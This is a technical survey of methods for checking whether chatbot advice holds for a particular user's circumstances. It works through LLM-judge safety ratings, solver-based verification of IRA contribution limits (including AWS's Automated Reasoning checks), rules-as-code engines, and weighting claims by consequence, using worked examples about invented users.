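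Whether unwise advice counts as a false claim depends partly on how the splitter rewrites the answer. If a splitter such as MedScore turned the command "Put the full amount in savings for now" into "Putting the full amount in savings is the best first step", the claim would be false for James, at least if "best" means cheapest. A verifier could then catch the problem, but only by judging a more strongly worded recommendation than the chatbot gave.

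Advice can also be safer for one user than for another even when its claims are equally true for both. A wealthy man with the same card debt would lose the same $47 a month by leaving $3,500 in savings, but a judge could reasonably rate the advice as safer for him because he can afford the loss.

### Whether the data separate the three

Neither study reports how many ratings fell for each reason, and the component scores aren't enough to work this out. A drop in the safeguards score alone might indicate a missing warning, but a false claim and an unwise recommendation would both increase the likelihood of harm. Kempermann and colleagues also tell the judge to consider safeguards when it assesses likelihood, so a missing warning can affect both scores.

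The failure codes that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella assigned to the 128 high-risk conversations come closer. They found no referral to a professional in 50 conversations and missing safety warnings in nine. But their most common code for bad advice, applied to 36 conversations, covers guidance that is "factually wrong, misinterpreted, or directly harmful", so it combines false claims with unwise advice. The codes also describe conversations that were high-risk without the profile, so they don't explain why adding a profile lowered other ratings.

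The published examples suggest that many of the falls in ratings had little to do with false claims. Kempermann and colleagues describe a diet plan as factually correct for a general audience but dangerous for Aisha, a 17-year-old recovering from anorexia. The plan tells the reader to eat less and weigh themselves once or twice a week, and only at the end does it advise people with a history of disordered eating to consult a professional. In a Brazilian conversation, ChatGPT encouraged a user to become closer to a relative who, according to the profile, had abused them as a child. A verifier might find no false claims in either answer.

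These examples may not be typical, since the researchers chose them to illustrate harm. The 276 medical answers with patient-specific truth labels contained an estimated 22 applicability errors, so at most 8% of them had one. In this study, 26% of the conversations that seemed low-risk without the user's profile became high-risk with it. The two samples are too different to compare precisely, but the 26% is not a rate of false claims.

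Kempermann and colleagues published their dataset, so someone could still label it. The public data from Roy Chowdhury and Garimella contain ratings, topics and demographics, which aren't enough to determine whether a particular claim was false.

### Whether the judge penalises vulnerability itself

A judge that reads about a user's poverty, illness and isolation may lower its rating regardless of the answer's content. In both studies, the context-aware prompt lets the judge subtract one point if the user is highly vulnerable and add one if the user has strong resources, after applying the other rules. The context-blind prompt has no such rule, and neither study reports how often the judge made this adjustment.

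If o3 subtracted the point every time, the rule would explain roughly half of the drop for high-vulnerability users. It could also explain the whole gap that remained in finance after users disclosed five facts, since that gap was less than one point. The evidence that disclosure isn't enough is therefore stronger for health, where the gap was 1.3 to 1.4 points.

The medium-vulnerability profiles allow a cleaner comparison because the one-point rule doesn't mention them. With these profiles, mean ratings fell by 0.5 to 1.0 points in health but by less than 0.3 in finance. So the profile probably has some effect beyond the rule, though it may be small in finance.

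The prompts from Kempermann and colleagues also differ in their scoring criteria. In the context-aware version, only "perfectly tailored advice" gets the lowest score for likelihood of harm, and safeguards that ignore the user's vulnerabilities count as merely adequate. But the chatbots couldn't tailor their advice because they hadn't received the profiles. Some of the drop may therefore come from the judge applying a stricter standard once it had a profile.

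Roy Chowdhury and Garimella avoided this problem by keeping the definitions of the three component scores identical in both prompts. With the profile, the judge rated harm as more likely and more severe, and the safeguards as less adequate. Changes in these scores explained 87.5% of the variation in how much the overall rating changed. They conclude that the rating dropped because the judge reassessed the answers, not because the prompt was worded differently.

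This test can't rule out a general penalty for vulnerability. The same model lists the user's vulnerabilities and then produces all three scores, so a general sense of danger could shift them all in the same direction. The overall rating should also follow the component scores closely, because the prompt includes an instruction to calculate it from them.

Other results do suggest that the judge considers how well the answer suits the user. Between 12% and 15% of conversations lost three or more points, which a one-point deduction can't explain by itself. Conversations about fitness were also more likely to become high-risk than conversations about symptoms with the same initial score. A uniform penalty wouldn't produce this difference, unless people who ask about fitness happen to have more worrying profiles.

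The results for age fit both explanations. Conversations from users aged 36 and over were 1.46 times as likely to become high-risk as those from users aged 18 to 25, after adjusting for topic and initial score. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella attribute this to the health problems that older users disclose. Those problems may make the advice more dangerous, but a judge that lowers the score whenever a user lists many illnesses would produce the same result.

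### A control for the judge's bias

Neither study gave the judge a profile that was equally worrying but irrelevant to the answer. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) used a similar control in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, which tested 13 models as safety judges. The models rated user requests that contained unfamiliar slang or referred to recent events, with no explanation, the correct explanation, or one taken from another request. On 194 English requests, the correct explanations raised the average F1 by 0.06, while the irrelevant ones caused no notable drop.

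This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that judges would ignore an irrelevant hardship in a user's profile. A definition of the wrong slang word is easy to dismiss, but a profile of someone with depression and no savings could make almost any advice look risky, even if neither fact is relevant to the advice.

A suitable control would change the profile and the answer separately. Let *k* be James's profile, and let *k′* be the same profile with the card debt replaced by an equally serious problem that doesn't affect the choice, such as hearing loss. Let *a*₀ be the original answer, and let *a*₁ be the same answer with repayment of card debt moved to the top. If *J(a, k)* is the judge's rating of an answer for a profile, the effect of the debt is

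$$D=[J(a_1,k)-J(a_0,k)]-[J(a_1,k')-J(a_0,k')].$$

If the judge subtracts a fixed amount for each vulnerable user, both ratings inside each pair of brackets fall equally, so the subtraction cancels out. If all four ratings are 3, *D* is zero and the ratings show no sign that the judge used the debt. If moving repayment to the top raises the rating from 3 to 5 for the James with debt and changes nothing for the other James, *D* is 2, and the judge's ratings reflect that this answer suits the James with debt better.

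People would need to confirm that the substitute problem is irrelevant. In *The Personalization Trap* (2025), annotators similarly checked whether test questions were sensitive to who was asking, and the researchers removed nine from each dataset. The test should also use the same prompt throughout, without the one-point adjustment, and repeat the ratings to measure random variation.

*APM* (2026) uses a related method to test whether models adapt their style to a user. It randomises which features of an answer each simulated user likes or dislikes, so a judge's bias towards long answers, for example, is as likely to lower an answer's score as to raise it. An answer written without the user's history therefore scores zero on average, however biased the judge is. Researchers can't randomise which advice would harm a real person, but they can balance the test so that each answer suits half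 of the profiles and is unsuitable for the other half.

Even a judge that passed such a test would give only a safety rating, so separating the three reasons would require more labels. Experts could mark whether each claim is true for the user and, separately, whether the recommended action is wise. To identify missing warnings, they would need to list the necessary ones before seeing the answer. Litvak and Liu did something similar. For each request, they marked two or three facts that could change whether the advice is safe, such as a heart condition in someone who wants to train for a marathon.

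## Computing a savings limit from the saver's own facts

James needs judgement to decide whether to save for retirement before paying off his credit cards, but he can calculate how much US law lets him save in a retirement account. A chatbot might tell him, "You can put the full amount into an individual retirement account this year." An individual retirement account (IRA) is a personal savings plan with tax advantages. A program given the rules and a few facts about James can check whether the claim is true for him.

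### One claim and three savers

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, announces the limits each autumn. For 2026 the cap is $7,500, and people aged 50 or over can add $1,100, according to the IRS's *401(k) limit increases to $24,500 for 2026, IRA limit increases to $7,500* (2025). Savers also can't contribute more than their taxable compensation for the year, which is mostly pay for work. If *B* is the cap for the saver's age at the end of the year and *w* is their taxable compensation, the limit for a traditional IRA is

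$$T=\min(B,w),\qquad B=\begin{cases}7500 & \text{under 50}\\ 8600 & \text{50 or over.}\end{cases}$$

For married couples who file a joint tax return, the IRS's *Contributions to Individual Retirement Arrangements (IRAs)* (2026) also allows the spouse who earns less to use the couple's combined compensation, minus the other spouse's IRA contributions, as *w*.

Income matters too if the saver chooses a Roth IRA, where contributions are never deductible but qualifying withdrawals are tax-free. The Roth limit shrinks as the saver's modified adjusted gross income *m* (income after certain deductions and adjustments) rises from a lower threshold *l* to an upper threshold *u*:

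$$T_{\text{Roth}}=T\left(1-\frac{m-l}{u-l}\right).$$

The saver rounds the result up to the next $10, and a limit between zero and $200 becomes $200. For single people in 2026, *l* is $153,000 and *u* is $168,000.

The three savers below are invented, and none has contributed to an IRA for 2026 yet. "The full amount" means the cap for the saver's age.

| Saver | Stated facts | Limit | "You can put in the full amount" |
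|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 52, single, wages of $60,000, traditional IRA | $8,600 | True |
| Ben | 30, single, wages and modified income of $160,000, Roth IRA | $4,000 | False |
| Carla | 45, married, wages of $3,800, husband's wages of $48,000, traditional IRA | $7,500 if they file jointly, $3,800 if separately | Undetermined |

If the chatbot had told Ana that the full amount was $7,500, she might have saved $1,100 less than the law allows. Ben's income is $7,000 into a $15,000-wide range, so his limit falls by 7/15, from $7,500 to $4,000. If he pays in $7,500 anyway, he owes a 6% tax on the extra $3,500, or $210, for every year the extra money stays in the account.

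The claim is false for Ben only because he wants a Roth account. A traditional IRA has no income ceiling, so he could put the full $7,500 into one, though he might not be able to deduct it from his taxable income. If a splitter drops the word "Roth", which may appear only in his question, the claim becomes "You can put the full amount into an IRA", which is true for him if any type of IRA counts.

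Carla's case follows an IRS example in which the limit for one spouse is $8,000 or $3,800, depending on how the couple files. She has given her age, both incomes and the type of account, but not her filing status.

### The verdicts in logic

Let *R* be the rules, *F* the facts that the asker has stated and *c* the claim. *R* and *F* entail *c*, written *R* ∪ *F* ⊨ *c*, if *c* holds in every situation that fits both the rules and the facts. The claim is then

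- true for the asker if *R* ∪ *F* ⊨ *c*,
- false for the asker if *R* ∪ *F* ⊨ ¬*c*, where ¬*c* means "not *c*",
- undetermined if *c* and ¬*c* are both still possible.

A solver, a program that searches for situations satisfying a set of logical conditions, can determine the verdict with two searches. The first is for a situation in which the rules, the facts and the claim all hold, and the second is for one in which the rules and facts hold but the claim doesn't.

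| Situation where the claim holds | Situation where it fails | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Exists | None | True (Ana) |
| None | Exists | False (Ben) |
| Exists | Exists | Undetermined (Carla) |
| None | None | The rules or facts contradict each other |

The last row needs its own label. Suppose Carla writes that she is single and that her husband earns $48,000. No situation fits both statements, and in standard logic a contradiction entails every claim. A program that ran only the second search would find no counterexample and report that she can contribute the full amount.

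Under this definition, a model's confidence doesn't affect the verdict. Because most couples file jointly, a model might estimate a 95% chance that Carla does, but the claim is still undetermined until she says how she files.

Strict entailment can leave a verdict undetermined because of tax exceptions that apply to almost nobody. For example, contributions to a section 501(c)(18) plan, generally a pension plan created before June 1959 and funded only by employees, reduce the IRA limit. If *R* includes that exception, even Ana's verdict is undetermined until she says that she isn't paying into such a plan. A builder can assume that she isn't, but the answer should then mention the assumption, because she never stated that fact.

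### Finding the question to ask

When a claim is undetermined, the situations that remain possible show which fact is missing. For Carla, the solver might return these two.

| | Claim holds | Claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| Filing status | Joint | Separate |
| Husband's IRA contribution | $0 | $2,000 |
| Carla's limit | $7,500 | $3,800 |

The situations differ in two facts, but only one affects the verdict. The program can find it by changing one fact at a time. If the couple files jointly and the husband contributes $2,000, Carla's limit is still $7,500. Even if he contributed $8,600, the most anyone can contribute, the couple would have $43,200 of compensation left to cover her contribution. Changing the filing status reverses the verdict, so the program should ask for the filing status.

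Sometimes the program can ask about a range instead of an exact figure. If Ben hadn't given his income, the program could ask whether it was below $153,000, since any lower figure leads to the same verdict. When several facts are missing, asking in the right order can make some questions unnecessary. If a saver has enough wages but hasn't mentioned income or account type, the program can ask about the account first, because the answer "traditional" settles the claim whatever the income.

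### How Amazon's checker works

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a checker of this kind, called Automated Reasoning checks, as part of Bedrock, its platform for building applications on language models. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, a customer uploads a document such as a staff handbook, and the system translates it into a policy made up of logical rules and a list of variables with written descriptions. The customer can correct the policy before using it.

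When a chatbot answers a question, several language models independently translate the exchange into those variables. The statements to check, usually from the answer, become claims, and the facts that affect them, usually from the question, become premises. A solver then compares the premises and claims with the policy.

In AWS's example, an employee writes that they work full-time, have been with the company for 18 months and want to know if they can take parental leave. The chatbot answers yes. The premises are `isFullTime = true` and `tenureMonths = 18`, and the claim is `eligibleForParentalLeave = true`. The policy contains the rule

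`(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)`

which means that full-time staff with more than 12 months' service are eligible. The premises meet both conditions, so the solver confirms the claim.

The system can return seven kinds of finding, and three of them correspond to the three verdicts.

| Finding | Meaning | Verdict for the asker |
|---|---|---|
| `VALID` | The policy and premises entail the claims | True |
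| `INVALID` | The claims contradict the policy, given the premises | False |
| `SATISFIABLE` | The claims could be true or false, depending on other conditions | Undetermined |
| `IMPOSSIBLE` | The premises conflict, or the policy contradicts itself | None until someone resolves the conflict |
| `TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS` | The models disagree about what the text means | None until someone settles the meaning |
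| `TOO_COMPLEX` | The input exceeds the system's capacity | None |
| `NO_TRANSLATIONS` | Some or all of the text doesn't match the policy's variables | None for that part |

A `SATISFIABLE` finding comes with one scenario in which the claims are true and one in which they are false. AWS recommends comparing the two to identify the missing conditions, then rewriting the answer, asking the user or adding a caveat. The legal scoring scheme rewards much the same actions. The system also distinguishes a missing fact from an unclear sentence.

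An answer's overall result is its worst finding, so one false limit alongside ten correct statements makes the whole answer `INVALID`. This rule suits advice better than an average such as FActScore.

The parental leave rule also shows how an incomplete policy can prevent a verdict of "false". Suppose a full-time employee with six months' service receives the same "yes". The rule makes longer-serving staff eligible but doesn't exclude anyone else. Under this rule alone, the employee might or might not be eligible, so the finding would be `SATISFIABLE`, although the employer probably meant the handbook to exclude them. The policy needs a second rule that *only* full-time staff with more than 12 months' service are eligible. An IRA policy has the same problem if it lists who can contribute the full amount but doesn't state that nobody else can.

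### Who measured the accuracy

Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) present the method behind the product in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. On their own benchmarks, the method exceeded 99% soundness, meaning it almost never reported a claim as valid when it wasn't. AWS was assessing its own technique. In another version of the paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues, 29 of the 30 authors are at AWS.

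A checker can be sound without being accurate if it approves very little. Suppose a checker reviews 900 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, and approves 90 of the correct ones and one of the wrong ones. It lets through only 1% of the errors, but it also fails to confirm 90% of the good advice. The second figure determines how often the system helps a saver.

Customers can adjust this balance by setting a minimum confidence score. The system calculates the score from the share of translating models whose translations agree. According to AWS, a high threshold such as 0.9 gives fewer but more accurate findings and labels more inputs `TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS`, while 0.5 gives more findings with a higher risk of mistranslation.

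The soundness figure also applies to checks against a policy. If the policy still has last year's IRA limit, the solver can apply it correctly and still get the wrong answer.

*VERAFI* (2025), which describes a system for answering financial questions, puts the same kind of translated rules in the language model's prompt as guidance instead of applying them to the finished answer. This may improve the answers, but it loses the solver's guarantee, because a model can fail to follow a rule in its prompt.

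### Tax and benefit rules as code

Programmers can also write the rules by hand, an approach known as "rules as code". OpenFisca, an open-source project, lets them express taxes and benefits as formulas with dated parameters. PolicyEngine, a non-profit whose software grew out of OpenFisca, calculates taxes and benefits for households in the UK and the US. Like a check on Medicaid limits, such software needs reference data by place and date, but it also needs formulas to calculate an amount from a household's facts.

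An engine of this kind calculates from facts to a result, so it doesn't return "undetermined" by itself. If an input is missing, OpenFisca uses a default such as zero or "false". For Carla, a default filing status would produce a definite limit that might be wrong. A checker can avoid this by running the engine once for each possible status and comparing the results. If they lead to different verdicts, the claim is undetermined and the checker can ask for the filing status.

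TaxCalcBench, a 2025 benchmark from the tax software company Column Tax, suggests why a checker might use an engine instead of asking a language model for the figure. The models had all the information they needed, but even the best computed fewer than a third of the simplified federal tax returns correctly. They misused tax tables, made arithmetic errors and misjudged eligibility. The benchmark compares models with correct returns, not with OpenFisca or PolicyEngine. Because models have improved a great deal since, it is now more useful for showing where to look for errors than for estimating how many to expect.

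### Earlier datasets of rules with conditions

Before chatbots became common, researchers were testing whether programs could notice missing facts. Saeidi, Bartolo and colleagues (2018) built ShARC, a dataset of about 32,000 items based on real rules, many from government websites. In one example, someone working in Canada asks whether they must keep paying UK National Insurance. The program reads the rule, the question and any details about the asker, then answers yes or no, marks the rule as irrelevant, or asks a follow-up question, such as how long the person has been abroad, which corresponds to the undetermined verdict.

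ConditionalQA, by Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov (2022), handles missing facts differently. The program answers questions from long UK government pages and states any conditions that the asker's story leaves open. For Carla, the answer would be "Yes, if you file a joint return." This is often more helpful than asking her a question because she can apply the condition herself. The models tested at the time had particular trouble choosing the right conditions.

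RuleArena (2024) tests harder calculations involving airline baggage fees, basketball transfers and taxes. An advice checker has to apply complicated rules and detect missing facts. RuleArena's problems generally supply the necessary facts, so they test the first ability more than the second.

### When the translation is wrong

The solver's guarantee doesn't cover the earlier step in which language models translate the text into logic. AWS acknowledges that this step can contain errors and says variable descriptions are the most important factor in its accuracy. Suppose a saver writes, "I'm 49 and I turn 50 in December." The IRS uses age at the end of the year, so the saver's limit is $8,600. If the policy describes the variable only as "the saver's age", the models may all enter 49. Because their translations match, the confidence score would be 1.0, and the solver would reject a correct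 claim that the saver can contribute $8,600.

Some facts may not reach the solver. AWS gives the example of a student who claims they can hand in homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the claim may be `VALID`. The finding will probably list the fake note as an untranslated premise, so an application has to read that field as well as the verdict. Similarly, an IRA policy without a variable for account type could allow Ben's full contribution.

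A wrong translation can still give the right verdict. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) studied translations that run without errors and produce the expected result but differ in meaning from a reference translation. For example, if a model turns "50 or older" into "older than 50", the verdicts for Ana and Ben stay the same. Only a saver who is exactly 50 exposes the mistake, so a policy needs test cases at every threshold.

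Their main benchmark has 950 translations that language models produced from 197 problems, and 260 of the translations had this fault. That share isn't an error rate for working systems, since the problems were benchmark material and the researchers left out translations that wouldn't run. The experiment is more useful for comparing ways of detecting the fault. Each method's score is an AUROC, the probability that it ranks a faithful translation above a faulty one, where 0.5 is chance.

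| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Solver's verdict alone | 0.500 |
| Agreement among five sampled translations | 0.863 |
| Model trained to recognise faulty translations | 0.961 |

The solver's score follows from the definition, because a faulty translation counts only if it gives the same verdict as the reference. Agreement between translations, the kind of signal Bedrock uses for its confidence score, helps considerably but misses mistakes the translations share. The trained model still scored 0.955 on the 652 items whose wording hadn't appeared in its training data. Five of the eight authors work at AWS, and four of them also worked on the Bedrock method.

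Another way to test a translation is to turn it back into English. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, by Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, describes a system that translates a rule into logic, the logic back into words, and those words into logic again. A formal tool checks whether the two logical versions match, and if they don't, the system tries to repair the step that caused the difference. The paper evaluates the system on two Texas codes, one on transportation and one on parks and wildlife.

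However, agreement after a round trip is only limited evidence that the logic is correct. A faulty condition such as "older than 50" is translated into English as "older than 50" and then back into the same faulty logic, so the versions match. In a separate comparison by Singh and colleagues, a round-trip check scored 0.578, only slightly better than chance. That comparison included many faults of this kind, and the method may do better on statutes, where it can also catch a translation that loses part of a long sentence.

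### Rules that need judgement or updating

Some IRA rules require judgement as well as arithmetic. Self-employed people can count net business earnings as compensation only if their own services are "a material income-producing factor". Someone who owns a car wash and spends three hours a week there may or may not qualify. A policy can include a yes-or-no variable for this, but the solver can't determine its value. If a language model fills it in during translation, an uncertain judgement enters the proof as a fact. Leaving the variable open gives an undetermined verdict, and the two scenarios show the owner which point to take to an accountant.

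Whoever encodes the rules also has to keep them current. The IRA cap stays at $7,500 in 2027, as Stimson (2026) reports in *IRS raises 401(k) contribution limit by $1,000 for 2027 as retirement savings*, but the Roth income range changes. ConsumerAffairs' *IRS raises 401(k) contribution limit to $25,500 for 2027* gives the new range for single people as $158,000 to $173,000. With the same income, Ben could contribute $6,500 for 2027 instead of $4,000. Someone who checked only whether the cap had changed would leave the old range in place.

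"This year" is also ambiguous in the first months of a year, because savers can contribute for the previous year until their tax return is due, usually in mid-April. If Ben pays into his account in February 2027, the payment could be for 2026 or 2027, so the checker needs the tax year.

AWS lets customers edit a draft policy while their application continues to use a numbered version. This keeps unfinished edits from affecting users, but a corrected limit also has no effect until someone releases a new version and connects the application to it.

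Official sources can also be out of date or wrong. The IRS web page on contribution limits gives the 2026 caps at the top, but its worked examples use 2020 figures and its links for Roth limits stop at 2024. The longer IRS publication has a Roth example in which a single person with a modified income of $150,000 has a limit of $6,530, while the worksheet beside it uses $151,000 and gets $6,540. The formula gives $6,540 for an income of $151,000 but the full $7,000 for $150,000. The same publication prints one of the 2026 thresholds for couples as "$252,0000", which a program that simply removes the comma would read as more than $2.5 million.

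A system that builds its policy from such a document can copy these mistakes. AWS produces a fidelity report that links each rule to its source statements and scores how well the policy represents the source. This helps a reviewer find a mistranslated rule, but a policy that copied the misprint could still score well. Comparing the figures with a second official document would catch the misprint, since the IRS announcement correctly gives the threshold as $252,000.

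### Facts that the saver gets wrong

The solver accepts the premises unless they contradict each other or the policy. A landlord who writes "I earn $40,000 a year" may mean rent, which the IRS doesn't count as compensation. If the translation sets taxable compensation to $40,000, the solver will approve a $7,500 contribution. If the landlord has no other income and no spouse with earnings on a joint return, the true limit is zero. The $7,500 would then be an excess contribution, and the 6% tax on it would cost $450 a year.

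Ben could make the opposite mistake by giving his salary instead of his modified adjusted gross income, since people usually know their salary better. If his salary is $160,000 but he puts $24,500 of it into his employer's retirement plan before tax, his modified adjusted gross income could be $135,500. He could then make the full Roth contribution, and the verdict "false" would be wrong even though he had reported his salary correctly.

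More careful questions can prevent some of these errors. A checker can ask an employee for the amounts in boxes 1 and 11 of Form W-2, the annual wage statement, because the IRS accepts box 1 minus any amount in box 11 as compensation. For the Roth limit, it can ask for the figures in the IRS worksheet instead of what the person "makes". The saver can still copy a number incorrectly, so the answer should repeat the facts it is based on, as in "This assumes that your modified income is $160,000."

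## One answer put through each kind of check

Coded rules can settle how much someone may save, but a chatbot's answer often covers several subjects, and a check that suits one may not suit another. Suppose Daniel, who is 34, weighs 45 kg and lives in Massachusetts, writes to a chatbot on 10 June 2026. He has a headache and asks how much paracetamol he can take. He lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) on 1 May and asks how long he has to appeal. His wife is pregnant, and he asks whether Medicaid would cover the pregnancy if their household income is 250% of the poverty level. He also wants to save in a traditional IRA. He will earn $3,800 this year and his wife will earn $78,000, but he doesn't mention how they file their taxes.

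The chatbot's answer contains ten claims.

| | Claim | True for | For Daniel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | You can take 1 g of paracetamol up to four times a day. | A healthy 70 kg adult | False, because he weighs 45 kg |
| 2 | You have 30 days from the judgment to file a notice of appeal. | Someone who lost to a private company | False, because the VA is a federal agency and he has 60 |
| 3 | Medicaid or CHIP covers pregnancy up to 305% of the poverty level. | Residents of Missouri and West Virginia | False, because the limit in Massachusetts is 205% |
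| 4 | You can put $7,500 into a traditional IRA for 2026. | A single 34-year-old who earns $50,000 | Undetermined until he gives his filing status |
| 5 | Too much paracetamol can damage the liver. | Everyone | True |
| 6 | Some cold remedies contain paracetamol. | Everyone | True |
| 7 | Rule 4 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure covers appeal deadlines. | Everyone | True |
| 8 | Medicaid income limits differ between states. | Everyone | True |
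| 9 | The federal poverty level depends on household size. | Everyone | True |
| 10 | Contributions to a Roth IRA are never deductible. | Everyone | True |

Claim 3 repeats an error that a real model made. Feng (2026) reports in *GT-FENG*, a framework for judging answers that depend on rules, that GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly gave 305% as the limit for Massachusetts. The example assumes that the Medicaid figures, which are for July 2025, still applied in June 2026. It also uses British and Irish dose limits, although a real checker would need American guidance for Daniel.

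### Expected verdicts

The verdicts in the table below are predicted from how each check works, since nobody has run the checks on this answer. They are based on the assumptions that each check works as intended and that a verifier without Daniel's facts accepts a claim if an official page states it as a normal rule.

| Check | Dose | Appeal | Medicaid | IRA | Claims 5–10 | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
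| Claim alone | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept all | 10 of 10 |
| Claim in general form | Accept | Accept | Reject | Accept | Accept all | 9 of 10 |
| User's facts written in | Reject | Reject | Reject | Undetermined | Accept all | 6 of 10 |
| Context given to the verifier | Reject | Reject | Reject | Undetermined | Accept all | 6 of 10 |
| Lookup by place and date | Accept | Accept | Reject | Accept | Accept one, no verdict on five | 4 of 5 checked |
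| Coded rules | Reject | Reject | Reject | Undetermined | No verdict | 0 of 4 checked |

**Claim alone.** The verifier receives "You can take 1 g of paracetamol up to four times a day" with no information about who "you" is. A leaflet for adults supports the dose, Rule 4(a)(1)(A) supports the 30 days, and the IRS announcement supports the $7,500. If the search finds Missouri's Medicaid page, the 305% passes too, and the answer scores 100% although four of its claims are wrong for Daniel. Kempermann and colleagues describe safety ratings made without context as defaulting to an implicit "average user". That default explains three of the wrong acceptances. It doesn't explain claim 3, the 305% figure, because there is no average state. Claim 3 passes only because the search happened to find a state where it is true.

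A more sceptical search might turn up the dose limits for adults under 50 kg. Iqbal and colleagues prompt their searching verifier to look for evidence that a statement is wrong, but in the same prompt they tell it to overlook generalisations with rare exceptions. The verifier could therefore find the rule that protects Daniel and still accept the claim.

**General form.** The dose claim becomes "Adults can take 1 g of paracetamol up to four times a day", and the Medicaid claim now covers pregnant women across the US. The wider wording makes it easier to notice that there is no national limit, so the verifier should reject 305%. It would also have to reject 205%, the figure Daniel needs. The other three claims pass because they are right for most adults, most people who lose federal civil cases and most savers under 50.

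**Facts written in.** An ordinary search can find guidance that contradicts "A 45 kg adult can take 1 g of paracetamol up to four times a day" and "Someone who lost to the VA has 30 days to appeal". The rewriter has to choose the right fact for each claim, since Daniel's weight has no bearing on his appeal. Adding his weight, state and income to claim 5 could make a true statement fail the check because no document describes such a person, which is why Gunjal and Durrett ask for minimal additions. The verifier also needs an "undetermined" label for the IRA claim.

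**Context given to the verifier.** The claims keep their original wording, and the verifier is given Daniel's question along with them. It can reach the same verdicts without a rewriter choosing the facts. If it is also given the whole answer, it may detect that claim 8, about limits differing between states, casts doubt on the single figure in claim 3.

Whether context helps depends heavily on the model. In the tests by Iqbal and colleagues, it helped GPT-5.4 but mostly hurt GPT-4o. Adding the question and answer as context also raised the cost of checking 3,735 single claims with GPT-5.4 from $10.27 to $17.67.

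**Lookup.** A table indexed by place and date gives 205% for Massachusetts, so the lookup rejects claim 3. The table's other three limits are for the right place and date but the wrong group. They are 30 days for ordinary federal appeals, 1 g four times a day for adults and $7,500 for savers under 50, and the lookup accepts all three.

Feng allows a table to have columns beyond quantity, place, date and definition, such as the population that a rule covers. With columns for body weight and type of opponent, the lookup could reject the dose and the deadline. The IRA limit would still be easier to calculate than to list, because it can change with every dollar a saver earns. Comparing entries confirms claim 8, but the other five general claims aren't values in the table.

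**Coded rules.** At 15 mg per kilogram, Daniel's maximum single dose is 675 mg. He has 60 days because his opponent is federal, and the limit in his state is 205%. The IRA claim is true if the couple file jointly but not if they file separately, so the program should ask how he files.

A program that assumed the missing fact could approve the contribution by mistake. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), which tested AI on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, describes calculating appeal deadlines from facts extracted from each case. If a case didn't mention a formal requirement, the researchers generally assumed the party had met it. This is reasonable for exam cases, but assuming a joint return for Daniel would change "undetermined" to "accept".

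### Weighting claims by consequence

A plain average gives Daniel's answer 60%, because six of its ten claims are true for him, but he will act on the four that are not. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) found that existing measures of factual precision were insensitive to errors in key information and could give similar scores to answers of very different quality.

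The risk levels in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* offer an alternative. Deadlines and eligibility are high-risk, claims that affect planning are medium-risk, and background statements are low-risk. The rubric covers law, not medicine, but an overdose clearly belongs at the top. With invented weights of 9, 3 and 1, the dose, the appeal and Medicaid get 9 each, the IRA gets 3, and the six general claims get 1 each. The share of the weight on claims that fail Daniel is then

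$$\frac{9+9+9+3}{9+9+9+3+6}=\frac{30}{36}\approx83\%.$$

The exact figure depends on the weights, which is why Taranukhin and Shwartz ask for a sensitivity analysis.

| Weights (high, medium, low) | Error with Daniel's facts | Error reported by the claim-alone check |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 40% | 0% |
| 3, 2, 1 | 65% | 0% |
| 9, 3, 1 | 83% | 0% |

The last column stays at zero because weights apply only to errors that a check has found. A developer who added weights to a context-blind checker would still report the answer as perfect.

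Weighting does make it harder to improve a score by adding safe statements. Iqbal and colleagues' guidelines include a real example, the claim that the safe amount of ibuprofen depends on several factors. This is true for everyone but doesn't specify a dose. If the chatbot added ten statements like this to Daniel's answer, the plain error rate would fall from 40% to 20%. With weights of 9, 3 and 1, it would fall from 83% to 65%.

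Choosing the weights is harder than applying them, and *All Claims Are Equal* acknowledges that it isn't clear where they should come from. *MAD-Fact* (2025) gives more weight to claims that more of its "expert" models mention when answering the same question. This could go wrong for Daniel, because several models might mention liver damage while few mention the exception for federal agencies. Weighting by consequence avoids this problem, but the consequence also depends on the user and the date. The 30-day claim can do Daniel more harm on 10 June than in early May.

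### What each check can and cannot do

| Check | Needs | Catches | Introduces | Breaks down when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | The claim and general evidence | Statements that are false for everyone | Acceptance of a normal rule for an exceptional user, and rejection of advice that suits only that user | Nothing shows who "you" is |
| General form | A rewriter that keeps every condition | Wrong general rules, and single figures for rules that vary by state | Loss of details, such as age, that made the claim right or wrong | No figure is right for most people |
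| Facts written in | The user's facts and a rewriter that picks the relevant ones | Rules that don't cover this user | Rejection of true claims because no document matches the added details | The relevant fact is missing, or the evidence covers only broader groups |
| Context given to the verifier | The user's question and a capable model | Mismatches that nobody anticipated, and facts that the answer misread | Verdicts swayed by a fluent answer or an irrelevant detail | A weak model ignores the context or accepts nearly everything |
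| Lookup | A current table with a column for every fact that changes the value | Outdated values, other places' values and the wrong reporting convention | Confirmation of a value meant for another group | Nobody has documented the rule, or the value changes with every dollar |
| Coded rules | Complete, current rules and the user's facts in the right fields | Wrong limits and missing facts | Mistranslated text and default values for unstated facts | The rule needs judgement, or the claim falls outside the rules |

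Daniel's case alone can't show whether a check is any good. A checker that rejected every dose, deadline and income limit would get his first three claims right. Suppose Maria is a healthy 34-year-old who weighs 70 kg, lives in Missouri, earns $50,000, is single and lost her case to a private company. All ten claims are true for her, so the same checker would reject three pieces of good advice. Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend pairing each test question with a copy that changes a detail such as the place, date or opponent. For example, if Daniel's opponent became a private company and nothing else changed, only the verdict on claim 2 should change.

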